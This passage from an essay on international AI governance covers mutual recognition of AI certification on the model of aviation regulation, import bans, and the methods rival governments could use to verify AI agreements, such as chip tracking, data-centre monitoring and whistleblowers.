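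The last step addresses a common weakness of sanctions, that each government hopes others will bear the cost. A government that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing access to everyone else's market. Trager and colleagues also expect countries with leading AI companies to prefer this arrangement to international inspections of firms, because foreign inspectors might steal technology.

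Aviation already works roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how each country oversees aviation and publishes the results, but leaves enforcement to national authorities. If America's FAA finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Countries also recognise one another's approvals. China, for instance, accepts foreign flight crew licences if the issuing country's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's.

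Mutual recognition avoids much duplicate testing, but it spreads one regulator's mistakes. Other countries had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA did. A mutual recognition agreement for AI should likewise let a country suspend a product that its partners still accept.

The import ban would be harder to enforce than the aviation rules. An airliner has to land where officials can stop it, but a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car's brakes. Trager and colleagues mention forestry, where auditors track certified wood from one owner to the next because it looks the same as any other wood. Doing this for every use of AI in every supply chain would be extremely laborious. The ban is more practical for products that contain AI, such as the dosing pump, whose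 maker could document where its model came from.

The plan also excludes military AI, and it needs governments to agree on minimum standards first. If the United States or China refused to join, the other members would have to give up a large part of the world's AI products or weaken the ban.

### What rival governments could verify

Rivals would want to check each other's compliance for themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assessed which agreements governments could verify at the time and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

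| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

In 2025, rivals could not have verified a treaty on computing in data centres, including one that allowed only certified models to run there. Harack and colleagues think rivals could do so within a few years if they installed special monitoring hardware and built a data centre that both sides had checked. This forecast is more credible because it rests on pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verification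 for weapons, because armies will not readily let a rival examine them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six methods that governments could combine. Three are technical: security features in chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each method had a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they were independent, a cheat would escape all six less than 2% of the time (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). With only the three that rely on people, a cheat would escape 12.5% of the time. Baker and colleagues think those three need relatively little preparation, though their effectiveness is unclear. They also think cheats could probably get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

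Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, likewise found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They gave their lowest readiness rating to chips that verify their own location or enforce rules on their use. The rating for location is already somewhat out of date, since Nvidia now requires some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking service. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to begin soon because it will only get harder.

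These measures would mostly catch large projects. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which would include training a frontier model but not running a copied one on a gaming computer. Barnett and colleagues hope that governments could leave consumer computers alone, but warn that this might not be possible if dangerous models had already spread or needed very little computing power. Governments might then have to limit sales of gaming chips or monitor some of them. That would be a major intrusion into people's lives, and it would be unnecessary if a government only wanted to make sure that the pumps in its hospitals were safe.
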